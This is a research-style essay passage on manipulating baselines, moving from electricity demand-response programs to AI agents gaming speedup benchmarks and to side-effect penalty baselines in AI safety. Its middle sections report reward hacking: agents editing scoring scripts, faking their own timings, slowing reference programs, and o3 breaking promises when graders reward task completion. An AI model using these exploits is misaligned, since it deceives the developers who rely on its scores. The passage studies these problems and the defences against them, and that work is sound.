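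The drawback is that the operator needs at least six enrolled factories for each one it calls. The assumptions are also demanding. If a shop gets 18 cents of comfort from 20 cents of extra cooling, wasting power costs it only 2 cents, and the chance of being called would have to be below 2 percent to keep it honest. Uncertainty about its own power use also weakens a factory's incentive to report honestly. Suppose its use is equally likely to be 180 or 220, and the chance of being called is one in six. With a penalty of 20 cents, reporting 220 instead of its average of 200 brings in an extra $3.33 and costs only $1.67 in extra penalties.

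### Making customers buy the baseline first

Hung-po Chao, and separately James Bushnell, Benjamin Hobbs and Frank Wolak, favoured having customers buy a quantity of electricity in advance, so that nobody has to estimate a baseline. Customers can then sell back whatever they don't use, and they pay the going price for anything they use beyond what they bought.

Suppose electricity is scarce one day in nine and sells for $1.00 per kilowatt-hour that day and 10 cents on the other eight. The average is 20 cents, which is also the price of buying in advance. The factory buys 200 kilowatt-hours for each of the nine days. On the scarce day, it stops a production line, uses 160 and sells back the other 40 for $40.

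If the factory buys 220 kilowatt-hours a day instead, the extra 20 a day cost it $36 over the nine days. It can sell them back for $20 on the scarce day and a total of $16 on the other eight, so it breaks even. Running an unneeded heater would lose money, because the factory would have to pay for the electricity.

This also prevents a double reward. In an ordinary program, the factory receives $1.00 for each kilowatt-hour it doesn't use and saves another 20 cents on its bill, so it would give up production worth $1.10 to save electricity worth $1.00. A factory that has bought its electricity in advance has already spent the 20 cents, so it receives only the $1.00.

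This result holds only if the advance price is right and customers don't know more than the seller. If the factory could still buy at 20 cents on a morning when the weather forecast implied a 50 percent chance of scarcity, each kilowatt-hour would be worth 55 cents on average, so the factory would buy as much as it could. A customer also faces a high bill if it needs more electricity on a scarce day than it bought in advance.

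Buying the baseline lets every customer respond in an emergency, whereas self-reporting leaves five out of six uncalled. But it requires a seller who can refuse to supply the electricity for free. Self-reporting doesn't, so it can work in a program that only pays people.

### Charging for the harm

Charging $1.00 for each kilowatt-hour used when power is scarce would give the factory the same reason to cut its use. Using 40 fewer kilowatt-hours would save it $40, whether it would otherwise have used 200 or 220. Buying the baseline works the same way, except that the customer pays for most of its electricity in advance at a steadier price.

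To reduce the bills, the operator could give every customer a fixed $200 rebate, which is equivalent to a baseline of 200 that nobody can change. But the charge would have to be compulsory. If customers could choose, those who expected to use less than 200 would join to profit from the rebate, and many of the others would stay out.

*A New Definition and Research Agenda for Demand Response* (Mathieu, Verbič and colleagues, 2025) traces the practice of charging more for electricity at busy hours to the 1890s. The obstacles now are mostly political. Higher prices during a heatwave are unpopular, and in the United States the states regulate retail prices while federal regulators oversee the wholesale markets where grid operators buy reductions in demand.

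In carbon programs, the buyer often has no authority over the seller. A European company buying credits can't require a landowner in Peru to buy permission to clear a forest before the company pays the landowner to keep it standing.

### Remedies and failures

The ratings below are judgments based on the examples and evidence above. "Mostly" means that the remedy works if its main assumptions hold.

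| Remedy | Honest error | Adverse selection | Forecast choice | Baseline inflation | Harm creation | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed benchmark | No | No | Yes | Mostly | Partly | Discourages those with the most to cut |
| Neutral forecaster | Partly | No | Yes | No | No | Slow to set up; loses local knowledge |
| Caps and discounts | Partly | No | Partly | Partly | Partly | Discourages real reductions |
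| Longer averaging window | No | No | No | Sometimes | No | Relies on older data |
| Surprise measurement | No | No | No | Partly | No | Harder for customers to check payments |
| Tests and penalties | No | Partly | No | Can worsen it | No | Drives out some reliable participants |
| Control group chosen by lottery | Mostly | Mostly | Yes | Mostly | No | Needs many participants and leaves some uncalled |
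| Matched outsiders, checked afterwards | Mostly | Partly | Mostly | Partly | Mostly | Delayed and uncertain payment |
| Self-reported baseline with penalty | Mostly | Mostly | Yes | Mostly | Mostly | Several customers enrolled for each one called |
| Purchased baseline | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Mostly | Mostly | Needs power to charge; exposes customers to high prices |
| Charge for the harm | Yes | Yes, if compulsory | Yes | Yes | Yes | Needs power to charge; unpopular |

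## Do AI agents manipulate the baselines they are scored against?

Developers also score some AI agents against a baseline. An AI agent is a language model that can run commands and edit files. One common task is to make a program run faster, and the agent's score depends on how much faster its version runs than the original, called the reference. An agent could therefore raise its score by slowing the reference, and a few have. But agents that cheat on these tasks usually fake the running time of their own version and leave the reference alone.

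### Two ways to raise a speedup score

Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?*, give the usual formula:

speedup = reference running time ÷ running time of the agent's version

If the reference takes 100 milliseconds and the agent's version takes 50, the score is 2. The agent could get the same score by leaving its own version at 100 and making the reference take 200. The reference time is the baseline, like the factory's 200 kilowatt-hours, but the program divides it by the outcome instead of subtracting the outcome from it.

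The factory earned the same dollar for every kilowatt-hour it added to its baseline, however much it really cut. A speedup score divides the reference's running time by the agent's, so an agent gains more from slowing the reference if its own code is legitimately faster. An extra millisecond on the reference adds 0.01 to the score of an agent whose code takes 100 milliseconds, and 0.1 if the code takes 10.

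Developers use speedup as a reward in reinforcement learning, which trains a model by strengthening whatever behaviour scores well. If an agent cheats successfully during training, it becomes more likely to cheat again.

This baseline is much easier to check than those in carbon and electricity programs, because an evaluator who suspects tampering can run an untouched copy of the original program on another machine. Nobody can rerun a hot afternoon to see how much electricity a factory would have used. The measurements are still noisy. Chen, Sun and colleagues timed 740 expert improvements that three benchmarks use as targets. They compared each one with the original code three times on each of four types of cloud machine, and only 461 met their benchmark's own standard every time.

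Evaluators can also make an agent look better by choosing a slow baseline. *AutoTuneBench* (Chen, 2026) reports a program that was 10.6 times as fast as a naive first draft, but only 2.03 times as fast as the version the agent started from.

### The Reward Hacking Benchmark

Reward hacking means raising a score by exploiting how it is measured instead of doing the task. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested how often 13 models did this when they could have done the work honestly. The tasks involved processing data, searching logs, rebuilding damaged datasets and speeding up programs. Thaman told each agent to complete the task and did not mention cheating or monitoring. Software logged every command and file change, then applied fixed rules to identify exploits such as copying leaked answers, skipping required steps or altering the scoring code.

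Exploit rates ranged from 0 percent for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 11.8 percent for OpenAI's o3 and 13.9 percent for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Tasks that involved speeding up programs produced the most exploits overall. All 13 models date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates do not describe the best current models.

In one of Thaman's examples, an agent was asked to make a matrix-multiplication program run four times as fast. It made only a superficial change to the program, but edited the benchmark script to cut the number of timed repetitions from ten to two and add 50 milliseconds to the baseline. The script reported a 5.1-fold speedup, of which Thaman attributes 4.7 to the edits. If the two effects multiply, the program itself became only about 9 percent faster.

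This example is weaker evidence than a log of a single run would be. Thaman calls it a synthetic reconstruction of patterns that recurred across runs, and doesn't count how often agents altered a baseline. Tampering of every kind made up 19 percent of the exploits, so changes to baselines made up at most that share. The edit would not have earned the agent any credit, because Thaman's grader, the software that assigns the score, measures running times itself and ignores the ones that agents report.

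Thaman also compared two DeepSeek models with the same architecture and initial training data. DeepSeek then trained DeepSeek-V3 mostly on examples of good answers, and R1-Zero by reinforcement learning. V3 exploited the benchmark in 0.6 percent of runs and R1-Zero in 13.9 percent, with a similar gap in all four kinds of task. This is strong evidence that the later training made the difference, but it doesn't show how much was due to reinforcement learning, because the later training also differed in other ways.

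Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, found an effect in the same direction as Thaman's but much smaller. They compared four pairs of models before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning. One of their eight tests checked whether a customer-service agent would avoid asking angry customers for a rating. Exploits became more common in every pair, by 32 to 170 percent. The increase from DeepSeek-V3 to DeepSeek-R1, a different model from R1-Zero, was 56 percent, whereas Thaman's two rates differ by a factor of 23.

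Thaman then made cheating harder by moving the grader and its files out of the agents' reach, removing stray files that gave away answers, randomizing intermediate outputs and checking each step. The average exploit rate fell from 6.5 to 0.8 percent, while the share of tasks that agents completed correctly barely changed, from 83.2 to 82.8 percent. Protecting the grader helped more than any other single change, but on its own it lowered the rate only to 3.8 percent.

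### Most cheating agents fake their own result

Much of the other evidence comes from agents that write GPU kernels, the small programs that do the heavy arithmetic in AI systems. In *SOL-ExecBench*, Lin, Modi and colleagues (2026) describe a benchmark of 235 kernel-writing problems from the chipmaker NVIDIA. They rejected 589 of the agents' submissions, or 14.5 percent, as exploits. In 259 of these, the agent had used less precise arithmetic than the problem required. Another 134 altered the functions that measure running time, 100 did work where the timer didn't record it, and 67 returned stored answers during the timed runs. All the exploits they list falsify the agent's own result rather than slow the reference.

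Other projects have found similar results. In *CUDA-L1* (2025), 82 of 250 programs written by an agent in training hid part of their running time. *Agentic Kernel Optimization* (2026) reports apparent speedups of more than 1,000-fold from programs that returned stored outputs. *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) lists six types of cheating, such as writing a kernel and never using it, but none of the six slows the reference.

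Agents probably favour these methods because they are easier. An agent already controls its own program, but it has to interfere with something else to slow the reference. Faking a running time close to zero also produces an enormous score by itself, so slowing the reference as well would add little.

These counts don't show that agents would leave the reference alone if they had access to it, because Lin and colleagues timed the reference separately and kept the baseline used for scoring private. The agents they tested therefore had little opportunity to tamper with either.

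The clearest case of agents slowing the reference program comes from an experiment in which researchers told them to cheat. Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, had one agent attack a benchmark, a second repair its scoring code, and a third check that honest solutions still passed. In two successful attacks on one problem, agents that could read the scoring code made the reference do useless work each time it ran. One of the agents' programs then appeared to run 93,862 times as fast as the reference. None of 49 attempts by agents that couldn't see the scoring code used this method. The experiment shows that agents can find the trick, but not that they would look for it without being told to cheat.

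Baseline tampering could be more common than it seems. The same researchers sampled ten results from the public archive of CUDA-Agent, a system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University that writes kernels. At least nine fitted a pattern in which the agent's program changes a precision setting it shares with the reference, putting the reference at a disadvantage.

If the agent's program left the reference on a slower setting than it would normally have used, that was baseline tampering. But if the reference would have used that setting anyway, the agent only sped up its own program by using less precise arithmetic. Zhong and colleagues describe the pattern in one line of an appendix and don't say how much of the speedup came from slowing the reference. Apart from this ambiguous case, the only documented baseline tampering is Thaman's reconstructed example and the two successes by agents told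 to cheat.

### Keeping the reference out of reach

AutoTuneBench lets the agent edit only one file, which contains neither the reference nor the timing code. The agent's program can read the scoring scripts but not change them. The benchmark also holds any speedup above tenfold for human review. This caught two programs that seemed to run 61,000 times as fast as the reference because they returned their input unchanged, which happened to be the right answer for the test data. A threshold this high would miss modest tampering, since slowing the reference by 20 percent would only raise an honest speedup of 1.5 to 1.8.

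Tam, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness*, restore the computer's numerical settings before timing the reference, so that a program cannot gain an apparent speedup by slowing the reference. They report that agents try to change these settings, but do not report how many of the attempts affected the reference. Safeguards like these show that benchmark designers consider the risk real, but give little information about how often agents act on it.

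Zhong and colleagues' repairs included running the reference and the agent's program in separate processes. The success rate of attacks by Gemini 3.1 Pro, a stronger model than the one that made the repairs, fell from 76 percent to zero. But the final version of the scoring code at first also rejected every honest solution the researchers tried. After they had an agent relax two defences, 98 percent of Gemini's honest solutions passed and the attacks still failed. Strict scoring code can reject good work, just as strict penalties can drive reliable factories out of demand response.

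Lin and colleagues also limit how much a slow baseline is worth, by measuring progress towards the fastest time the hardware could theoretically allow:

score = (baseline − limit) ÷ [(baseline − limit) + (agent's time − limit)]

Suppose the hardware limit is 50 milliseconds, the baseline is 100 and the agent's program takes 75. The score is 0.67. Doubling the baseline to 200 would raise the score to 0.86, whereas it would double an ordinary speedup score from 1.33 to 2.67. The score exceeds 1 only if a program appears to beat the hardware limit, which the researchers treat as a reason to inspect the program.

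### Changing the record or changing the world

When an agent adds 50 milliseconds to a recorded baseline, the original program's speed doesn't change, so anyone can expose the false number by running the program again. If the agent instead makes the original program do extra work during a test, it slows down only in that test, so running a fresh copy elsewhere would still expose the trick.

An agent could do more harm by changing the real conditions that the baseline describes. Suppose a company rewards an agent for making its website respond faster than it did last month. The site normally responds in 200 milliseconds. The agent slows it to 300 for a month, then restores it to 200 and collects a reward for a 1.5-fold speedup. The company's logs are accurate, and its customers really did wait longer. The paper mill in Rumford did the same when it turned down its generator for the five days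 that set its baseline.

There appears to be no documented case of a trained AI system manipulating the baseline it is scored against. The closest example is a home battery controller that Ellman and Xiao simulated, which drew extra power on the evenings that set its baseline. The controller was a conventional optimizer that worked from the program's rules rather than learning from rewards.

The lack of cases is only mildly reassuring, because few tests give an agent the chance to manipulate its baseline. The agent has to be working before the evaluator sets the baseline and still be working when the reward is given. Thaman's agents had 15 minutes for each task, and most speed benchmarks use a reference that someone else wrote beforehand. For the same reason, research on baselines that an agent can influence has mostly been theoretical, as part of work on AI side effects.

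SOL-ExecBench may eventually create a mild version of this incentive. Its scoring baselines are the fastest valid programs that agents have produced so far, and NVIDIA may replace them as better ones appear. An agent that expected to be scored again could hold back its fastest program to keep the next baseline slow, like a factory that delays replacing an old motor. Nobody has reported an agent doing this. Holding back would achieve little if another agent submitted an equally fast program, since NVIDIA picks the fastest program from many agents.

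### Is reward-seeking growing?

An agent is more likely to tamper with a baseline if it pays attention to how the grader works. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) calls a model reward-seeking to the extent that it does what it believes the grader rewards. Reward-seeking is hard to detect with ordinary tests because a reward-seeking model behaves well whenever it believes the grader rewards good behaviour.

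The researchers, from OpenAI and the safety lab Apollo Research, took snapshots of o3 from early and late in one reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. They made two copies of each snapshot and trained them on invented documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and an OpenAI leadership that prefers honesty, while the other's described the reverse. Each copy then had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to complete a coding task. The table shows how often each copy broke the promise.

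| Snapshot of o3 | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

This comparison is as good as one between customers assigned by lottery, because the two copies differ only in what the researchers taught them. Across 14 coding tests, o3 also sided with the grader more as its training progressed, though the trend was stronger in some tests than in others. Its choices changed comparatively little when the conflict was between two other parties, such as users and developers.

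Training a model to cheat also had a large effect. The researchers compared gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download, with a version that others had trained to cheat on tests. On average, the original shifted its behaviour 33 percentage points towards what it believed the grader wanted, while the version trained to cheat shifted 86 points.

The study is strong evidence that reinforcement learning can increase reward-seeking. It is weaker evidence about the models people use, because it followed a single training run of an older model and left out the safety training a released model would get. None of its tests involved a baseline. Other evidence suggests that agents cheat more when they can see how they are scored. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*, published in June 2025 by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, reported that o3 cheated in 0.7 percent of runs on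 one set of tasks and more than 43 times as often on another. METR suggested that the second set may have encouraged cheating by showing the model the entire scoring function, though those tasks may also have been harder.

It is less clear whether released models are becoming more prone to cheating. In Thaman's tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had an exploit rate of 3.9 percent, while the newer Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a rate of zero on the standard tasks and 1.8 percent on harder versions. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents one set of tests, kept another hidden, and used the difference between an agent's results on the two sets as a measure of reward hacking. The difference was smaller for more capable models. Part of it must reflect honest failure, though, because a weak model may write code that passes simple tests but breaks when a hidden test combines several features.

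SpecBench's results were worse on longer tasks. For every tenfold increase in program size, the difference among the worst tenth of results grew by about 27 percentage points. Long projects would also give an agent more time to influence a baseline before anyone measures it.

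## What goes wrong when an agent can influence its own counterfactual?

An agent that works for weeks in the same place has many chances to influence its baseline, because whatever it does changes what would happen if it then stopped. AI researchers encountered this problem while trying to keep agents from doing damage that nobody had thought to forbid. They proposed penalizing an agent for changing the world, which meant choosing a baseline to compare the world with. Each of the three main choices of baseline gives an agent a reason to misbehave in at least one simple example. The problem gets worse when designers reward improvements on the baseline instead of penalizing departures from it.

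### Three baselines for a side-effect penalty

Suppose a robot has to cross a room quickly and a vase stands on the shortest route. If its reward depends only on speed, the robot will walk into the vase. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract a penalty for such damage at every step:

total reward = task reward − β × d(sₜ, bₜ)

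Here sₜ is the state of the world at step t, bₜ is the baseline state, d measures how far apart the two are, and β sets the weight of the penalty. The baseline is a whole state of the world rather than a number of kilowatt-hours or tonnes, but it serves the same purpose.

Let N(s) be the state that follows from s if the agent does nothing for one step. The three baselines are then:

| Baseline | Definition | Meaning |
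|---|---|---|
| Starting state | bₜ = s₀ | The world as it was at the start |
| Inaction | bₜ = N applied t times to s₀ | The world as it would be now if the agent had done nothing since the start |
| Stepwise inaction | bₜ = N(sₜ₋₁) | The world as it would be now if the agent had done nothing at this step only |

The two inaction baselines agree at the first step and drift apart as the agent acts.

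For d, the researchers favour a measure called relative reachability. It compares how hard each possible state of the world is to reach now with how hard it would be to reach from the baseline, then averages the increase in difficulty across all states. Breaking a vase, for example, puts every state with an intact vase out of reach. An alternative, attainable utility, measures how much the agent's ability to achieve a range of other goals has changed.

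### Sushi and vases on a conveyor belt

In one test world, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry customer while the agent walks to a goal nearby. Under the starting-state baseline, the sushi being eaten counts as damage because it was there at the start and is now gone. The agent can avoid the penalty by taking the sushi off the belt, which Krakovna and colleagues call interference. An agent with no penalty scored 0.8 on a scale where 1 is the desired behaviour and 0 is taking the sushi. An agent penalised using the starting-state baseline with either relative reachability or attainable utility scored 0, so the penalty made its behaviour worse.

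The inaction baseline solves this, since the customer would have eaten the sushi anyway. But it fails in a second world, where the belt carries a vase that will break when it reaches the end, and the agent earns 50 points for lifting it off. If the agent had done nothing, the vase would have broken, so every step the vase stays safe counts as a departure from the baseline. Suppose the penalty is 1 point a step. An agent that saves the vase at step 2 and leaves it alone loses 19 points by step 20. An agent that collects the 50 points, then puts the vase back and lets it break, loses only a few. Undoing the rescue in this way is called offsetting, and agents trained with most versions of the inaction penalty did it. Offsetting disappeared in versions that penalized only irreversible losses, because the agent can always put the vase back on the belt, so saving it brings no penalty.

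Under the stepwise baseline, each comparison starts from the agent's current state. The agent incurs at most one penalty for lifting the vase, at the moment it does so, and gains nothing by putting it back. In these tests, the stepwise baseline produced neither interference nor offsetting.

But it treats the results of earlier actions as given. Suppose the agent itself puts a vase on the belt. At that step the vase is intact whether or not the agent acts, so there is no penalty. When the vase falls and breaks a few steps later, there is still no penalty, because it was already on the belt and would have broken even if the agent had done nothing at that step. To catch delayed harm like this, the researchers run both worlds forward with the agent doing nothing and compare the two forecasts, which they call inaction rollouts.

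The agents in these experiments had a perfect model of what would happen if they did nothing, so the experiments separate the effect of choosing a baseline from the problem of estimating one. An evaluator outside a simulation would have to do both.

### When an agent should undo what it did

Two years later, *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) argued that removing every reason for offsetting had gone too far. In its example, an agent has to open the front door to leave the house and go to a shop. The agent should obviously close the door behind it, because otherwise the wind will knock over a vase inside.

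With the stepwise baseline and rollouts, the agent incurs a penalty for the vase when it opens the door, because the forecast shows the vase breaking. The penalty applies whether or not the agent closes the door afterwards. Once it is outside, a broken vase is the default, so walking away adds no further penalty. A measure that penalizes differences in either direction would even penalize the agent for closing the door, since an intact vase would then differ from the baseline. Krakovna and colleagues therefore recommend returning to the inaction baseline, which gives the agent a reason to close the door.

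They explain that closing the door is good because the open door was only a means to reach the shop, while putting the vase back on the belt is bad because the safe vase was the purpose of the task. They suggest that designers express this distinction in the task reward, by rewarding the agent for every step on which the vase is safe instead of once for lifting it.

*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) accepts the distinction but finds three problems with this remedy. A reward large enough to stop the agent undoing its work may also make it ignore other damage. Many tasks have no clear finished state to reward. And an agent that keeps receiving reward after the task is done has a reason to resist being shut down. The paper concludes that offsetting is an unsolved problem and needs a new baseline.

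A compromise is to restart the inaction baseline periodically. Naiff and Goel (2023) point out in *Low-impact agency* that an agent would then clean up after itself within each window, as with the door, but would have no reason to reverse something it did long ago. Reversing old changes is more dangerous because people may have come to rely on them. Damage that appears only after the window closes would still not be counted.

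### Paying for prevention one step at a time

The door example suggests an obvious repair, which is to pay the agent for closing the door. The penalty becomes a payment that can be positive or negative:

payment at step t = harm if the agent does nothing at this step − harm given what it does

If the vase is worth 10 points and the evaluator looks far enough ahead, the agent loses 10 points for opening the door and gains 10 for closing it, so it now closes the door. But the same rule can also reward the agent for endangering vases.

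Suppose a vase stands safely beside the belt and would fall three steps after someone put it on the belt. The agent puts the vase on the belt, waits, and lifts it off at the last moment. The table shows what the agent earns under three ways of counting harm.

| Step | What the agent does | Harm by the end of this step | All later harm | All later harm, reduced by 10% per step of delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
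| 1 | Puts the vase on the belt | 0 | −10 | −8.1 |
| 2 | Waits | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | Lifts the vase off | +10 | +10 | +10 |
| Total | | +10 | 0 | +1.9 |

If the evaluator counts only immediate harm, the agent can go through this routine six times in 20 steps and earn 60 points for rescuing a vase that was in no danger until the agent intervened. Looking two steps ahead would fix this example but not one with a slower belt, because the agent can earn points from any danger that takes longer to arrive than the evaluator looks ahead.

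The middle total is zero for a general reason. Let H(s) be all the harm that would follow if the agent did nothing from state s onward, and let hₜ be the harm that occurs during step t. The payment at step t is then H(sₜ₋₁) − hₜ − H(sₜ). When the payments are added up, H(s₁) appears once with a minus sign and once with a plus sign, and so does every later H except the last. What remains is

total payment = H(s₀) − harm that occurred − harm still to come

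This is the payment the agent would get under the inaction baseline. So the evaluator can safely add up stepwise payments if it charges delayed harm in full when the danger begins. If it discounts later harm, as in the last column, it must discount later payments at the same rate. The credit of 10 at step 3 would then be worth 8.1 at step 1, and the total would again be zero.

The cancellation also requires the evaluator to recognize dangers as reliably when they begin as when they end. Suppose the evaluator notices only six in ten of the vases the agent puts on the belt, but the agent reports every one it lifts off. The agent then loses an average of 6 points for starting a danger and gains 10 for stopping it. This is the most worrying of these failures in practice, because an agent gains by reporting its rescues and has no reason to report how the dangers began.

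Naiff and Goel describe a side-effect penalty with similar arithmetic. It penalizes the agent only for the change in its distance from the baseline since the previous step, so the total penalty depends only on the final state. An agent can't gain by cycling through the same states, but it also receives no penalty for a disruption that it reverses before the end.

Penalizing an agent for all the effects of its action requires forecasting everything that follows from it, and such forecasts may be worthless over long periods. Lindner and colleagues note that in many environments a small action soon makes the world very different from what it would otherwise have been. For example, an agent that drives to a warehouse changes next month's weather. Counting all such differences makes almost any action's impact look enormous, but ignoring everything beyond next week could miss harms that develop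 slowly.

Doing nothing can also be a poor baseline. If a self-driving car stops steering on a winding road, it crashes. Krakovna and colleagues used this example to show that a stepwise penalty would not penalize the car for spilling its passenger's coffee, since the crash would have spilled it anyway. Paying for prevention makes the problem worse. If the evaluator looks only one bend ahead, the car earns credit for preventing a crash at every bend, and would earn more by taking a road with more bends.

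### Difference rewards

The idea of rewarding an agent for what it adds relative to a counterfactual comes from earlier work on teams, where designers want each agent to serve the whole group. They could give every agent the team's total score, but in a large team one agent's contribution is hard to detect among everyone else's. *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* treats this as a signal-to-noise problem.

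A difference reward subtracts what the team would have scored without the agent:

agent's reward = G(everyone's actions) − G(everyone's actions except this agent's)

Suppose the team scores 60 if an agent chooses Tuesday, 63 if it chooses Wednesday, and 58 without the agent. The agent's reward is the team's score minus 58, so it gets 2 for Tuesday and 5 for Wednesday. Wednesday is still better by 3, because the designer subtracts the same 58 either way. *Improving Search Algorithms by Using Intelligent Coordinates* shows more generally that the designer can subtract any quantity that doesn't depend on the agent's own move, and the moves that raise the agent's reward will still be the ones that raise the team's score.

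In *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems*, Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer (1999) tested this on 168 simulated agents that each chose one night a week to visit a bar. Each night went best with about six visitors. When agents shared the value of the night they attended, they spread evenly across the week and overcrowded every night. With difference rewards, they learned the best arrangement, in which six nights had six visitors each and the other 132 agents crowded into the seventh. Agents that all received the team's score also learned this arrangement, but took 6,500 weeks, more than 30 times as long.

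The bar is an easy case because the agent's choice one week has little effect on what the bar would be like without the agent the next week. A harder case is a warehouse robot that can either hang up the only key to a storeroom on Monday evening or keep it. Keeping the key slows everyone down a little on Tuesday, but if the robot then did nothing, the others couldn't get into the storeroom at all.

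| Tuesday | Robot hung up the key | Robot kept the key |
|---|---|---|
| Parcels the team delivers | 100 | 95 |
| Parcels if the robot does nothing on Tuesday | 90 | 50 |
| Difference reward | 10 | 45 |

When the robot keeps the key, the team's total falls by five parcels, but the robot's own reward more than quadruples. Subtracting the 50 doesn't change Tuesday's best action, as expected in theory, because nothing the robot does on Tuesday can change that number. But the robot had already changed it on Monday, and it gained by making the team do worse without it, just as the agent with the vase gained by making its own inaction more harmful.

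Wolpert and colleagues avoid this in their proof by requiring the designer to remove the agent's "effect set", which is everything the agent influences at all later times. In the warehouse, the comparison would have to remove the robot and put the key back on its hook. The team would then deliver 90 parcels without the robot whether or not the robot had kept the key, and keeping the key would earn the robot 5 instead of 10.

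The designer can set everything in the effect set to a fixed value, even if the resulting state could never happen, and calculate the score from there, without simulating what the others would really have done. But the designer has to know what belongs in the set, which here means knowing that the key is missing because of the robot. The method also becomes less useful as the agent's influence grows, because the subtraction reduces noise best when the effect set is a small part of the system. An agent that runs most of a warehouse affects nearly everything in it.

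### Why a similar subtraction is harmless in training

Developers subtract baselines constantly when they train AI models by reinforcement learning, usually without creating this problem. In a policy-gradient method, the developer runs the model, scores what follows each action, and makes actions with high scores more likely. Raw scores are noisy, so the developer subtracts a baseline, typically the average score expected from the current state:

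weight on an action = total reward from that step onward − baseline for that state

Suppose a model chooses between A and B with equal probability, and the developer subtracts 100 from both scores. Half the time this pushes the model away from A, and half the time it pushes the model equally hard away from B, so the pushes cancel on average. They also cancel when the probabilities are unequal, because the probabilities must add up to one. But if the developer subtracted 100 after A and 90 after B, the model would drift towards B even if both actions had earned the same score. The baseline, which is the amount subtracted, must therefore not depend on the action it helps to score. *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (2026) states the standard version of this rule, that a baseline doesn't bias the gradient as long as it is a function of the state.

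This baseline depends on a state that earlier actions helped produce, but it doesn't fail as the robot's reward did, because the developer subtracts Tuesday's baseline only when scoring Tuesday's action. Monday's choice receives credit for the parcels the team actually delivers afterwards. If the team delivers 100 on Monday either way, hanging up the key scores 200 over two days and keeping it scores 195, before the same baseline is subtracted from both. The difference reward failed because the subtraction was part of Tuesday's reward, which a robot could plan for on Monday.

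Several recent methods for dividing credit depend on this rule. *On the Use and Misuse of Absorbing States in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) traces the baselines used in team training back to difference rewards. These baselines average over the actions an agent might have taken instead of removing the agent. *Addressing Exogenous Variability in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes this kind of comparison with the recorded state held fixed. *DeltaTrace* (2026), which concerns reasoning in language models, compares an action with another drawn independently from the same point in the history. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) proves that subtracting the team's result without an agent introduces no bias if that result is independent of the agent's sampled actions. The subtraction reduces noise only under a further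 condition, so an unbiased baseline can still be unhelpful.

A common shortcut, used in a popular training method called GRPO, breaks the rule slightly. The developer has a model attempt the same task several times and uses the group's average score as the baseline. *Dr. Kernel* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a paper on training a model to write fast GPU code, points out that each attempt's own score is part of that average. Suppose one of four attempts scores 8 and the others score 0. The average is 2, so the successful attempt gets a weight of 6. If the baseline were the average of the other three attempts, it would get a weight of 8.

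With N attempts, including an attempt in its own average multiplies the expected update by 1 − 1/N, which halves it with two attempts and reduces it by about 6 percent with sixteen. The update still points in the right direction, so the model doesn't learn to manipulate anything. But when a task has several rounds and some attempts drop out early, later rounds have smaller groups, so their updates shrink more. Liu and colleagues fix this by leaving each attempt out of its own average.

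A steel company that helps set its industry's benchmark has the same kind of influence, except that it gains from raising the benchmark, while a successful attempt loses from raising the average. Leaving the company's own mills out of the benchmark would help there too. In both cases, the remedy works only if the remaining results are independent. If several attempts shared a computer, for example, one could slow the others down and so lower its own baseline.

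### The path from action to baseline

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, provide a way to describe all these cases at once. They draw a decision problem as a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, and mark the agent's decision and its reward. An agent has what they call an instrumental control incentive over some quantity X if influencing X is a way to influence its reward. They prove that the diagram allows such an incentive if and only if a chain of arrows runs from the decision to X and on to the reward:

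decision → X → reward

When a payment depends on a baseline, the designer has to make sure that the agent either can't influence the baseline or earns nothing by doing so.

| Baseline | Possible route from an action to the baseline |
|---|---|
| Starting state, or inaction since the start | None, if the evaluator calculates it from the starting state alone |
| Stepwise inaction | Earlier actions change the state from which the comparison starts |
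| Average of a customer's recent days | Each day's use enters the average |
| Group average including the agent's own attempt | The agent's score enters the average |
| Group average of the other attempts | None, if the attempts are independent |
| Control group chosen by lottery | Changes made in both groups, such as an unneeded heater in every home |

A route in the diagram doesn't guarantee an incentive. The stepwise payments for the vase had such a route, but the agent earned nothing from it when the evaluator charged all later harm in full, because the charge at one step cancelled the credit at another. The diagram can't show this because it contains no quantities. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't compare the strengths of different incentives and that it depends on knowing the causal relationships. Their theorem also covers only a single decision, so to apply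 it to a series of decisions, the designer has to assume how the agent will act later.

A bad baseline can also pass the test. The inaction baseline passes, but agents still put the vase back on the belt to bring the outcome closer to the baseline, without needing to influence the baseline itself. A later paper, *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024), separates the incentive to control something from the intention to do so, but keeps the limit that an agent can cause only what lies downstream of its decision. Making the baseline independent of the agent's decisions is therefore more dependable than trying to work out what the agent intended.

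### What it costs to cut the path

The designer can sometimes prevent the agent from influencing the baseline, for example by having someone else measure it before the agent starts work. Where this is impossible, *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes excluding the effect of that influence from the reward. The designer calculates the reward for each action as if a protected part of the world had developed as it would have without that action.

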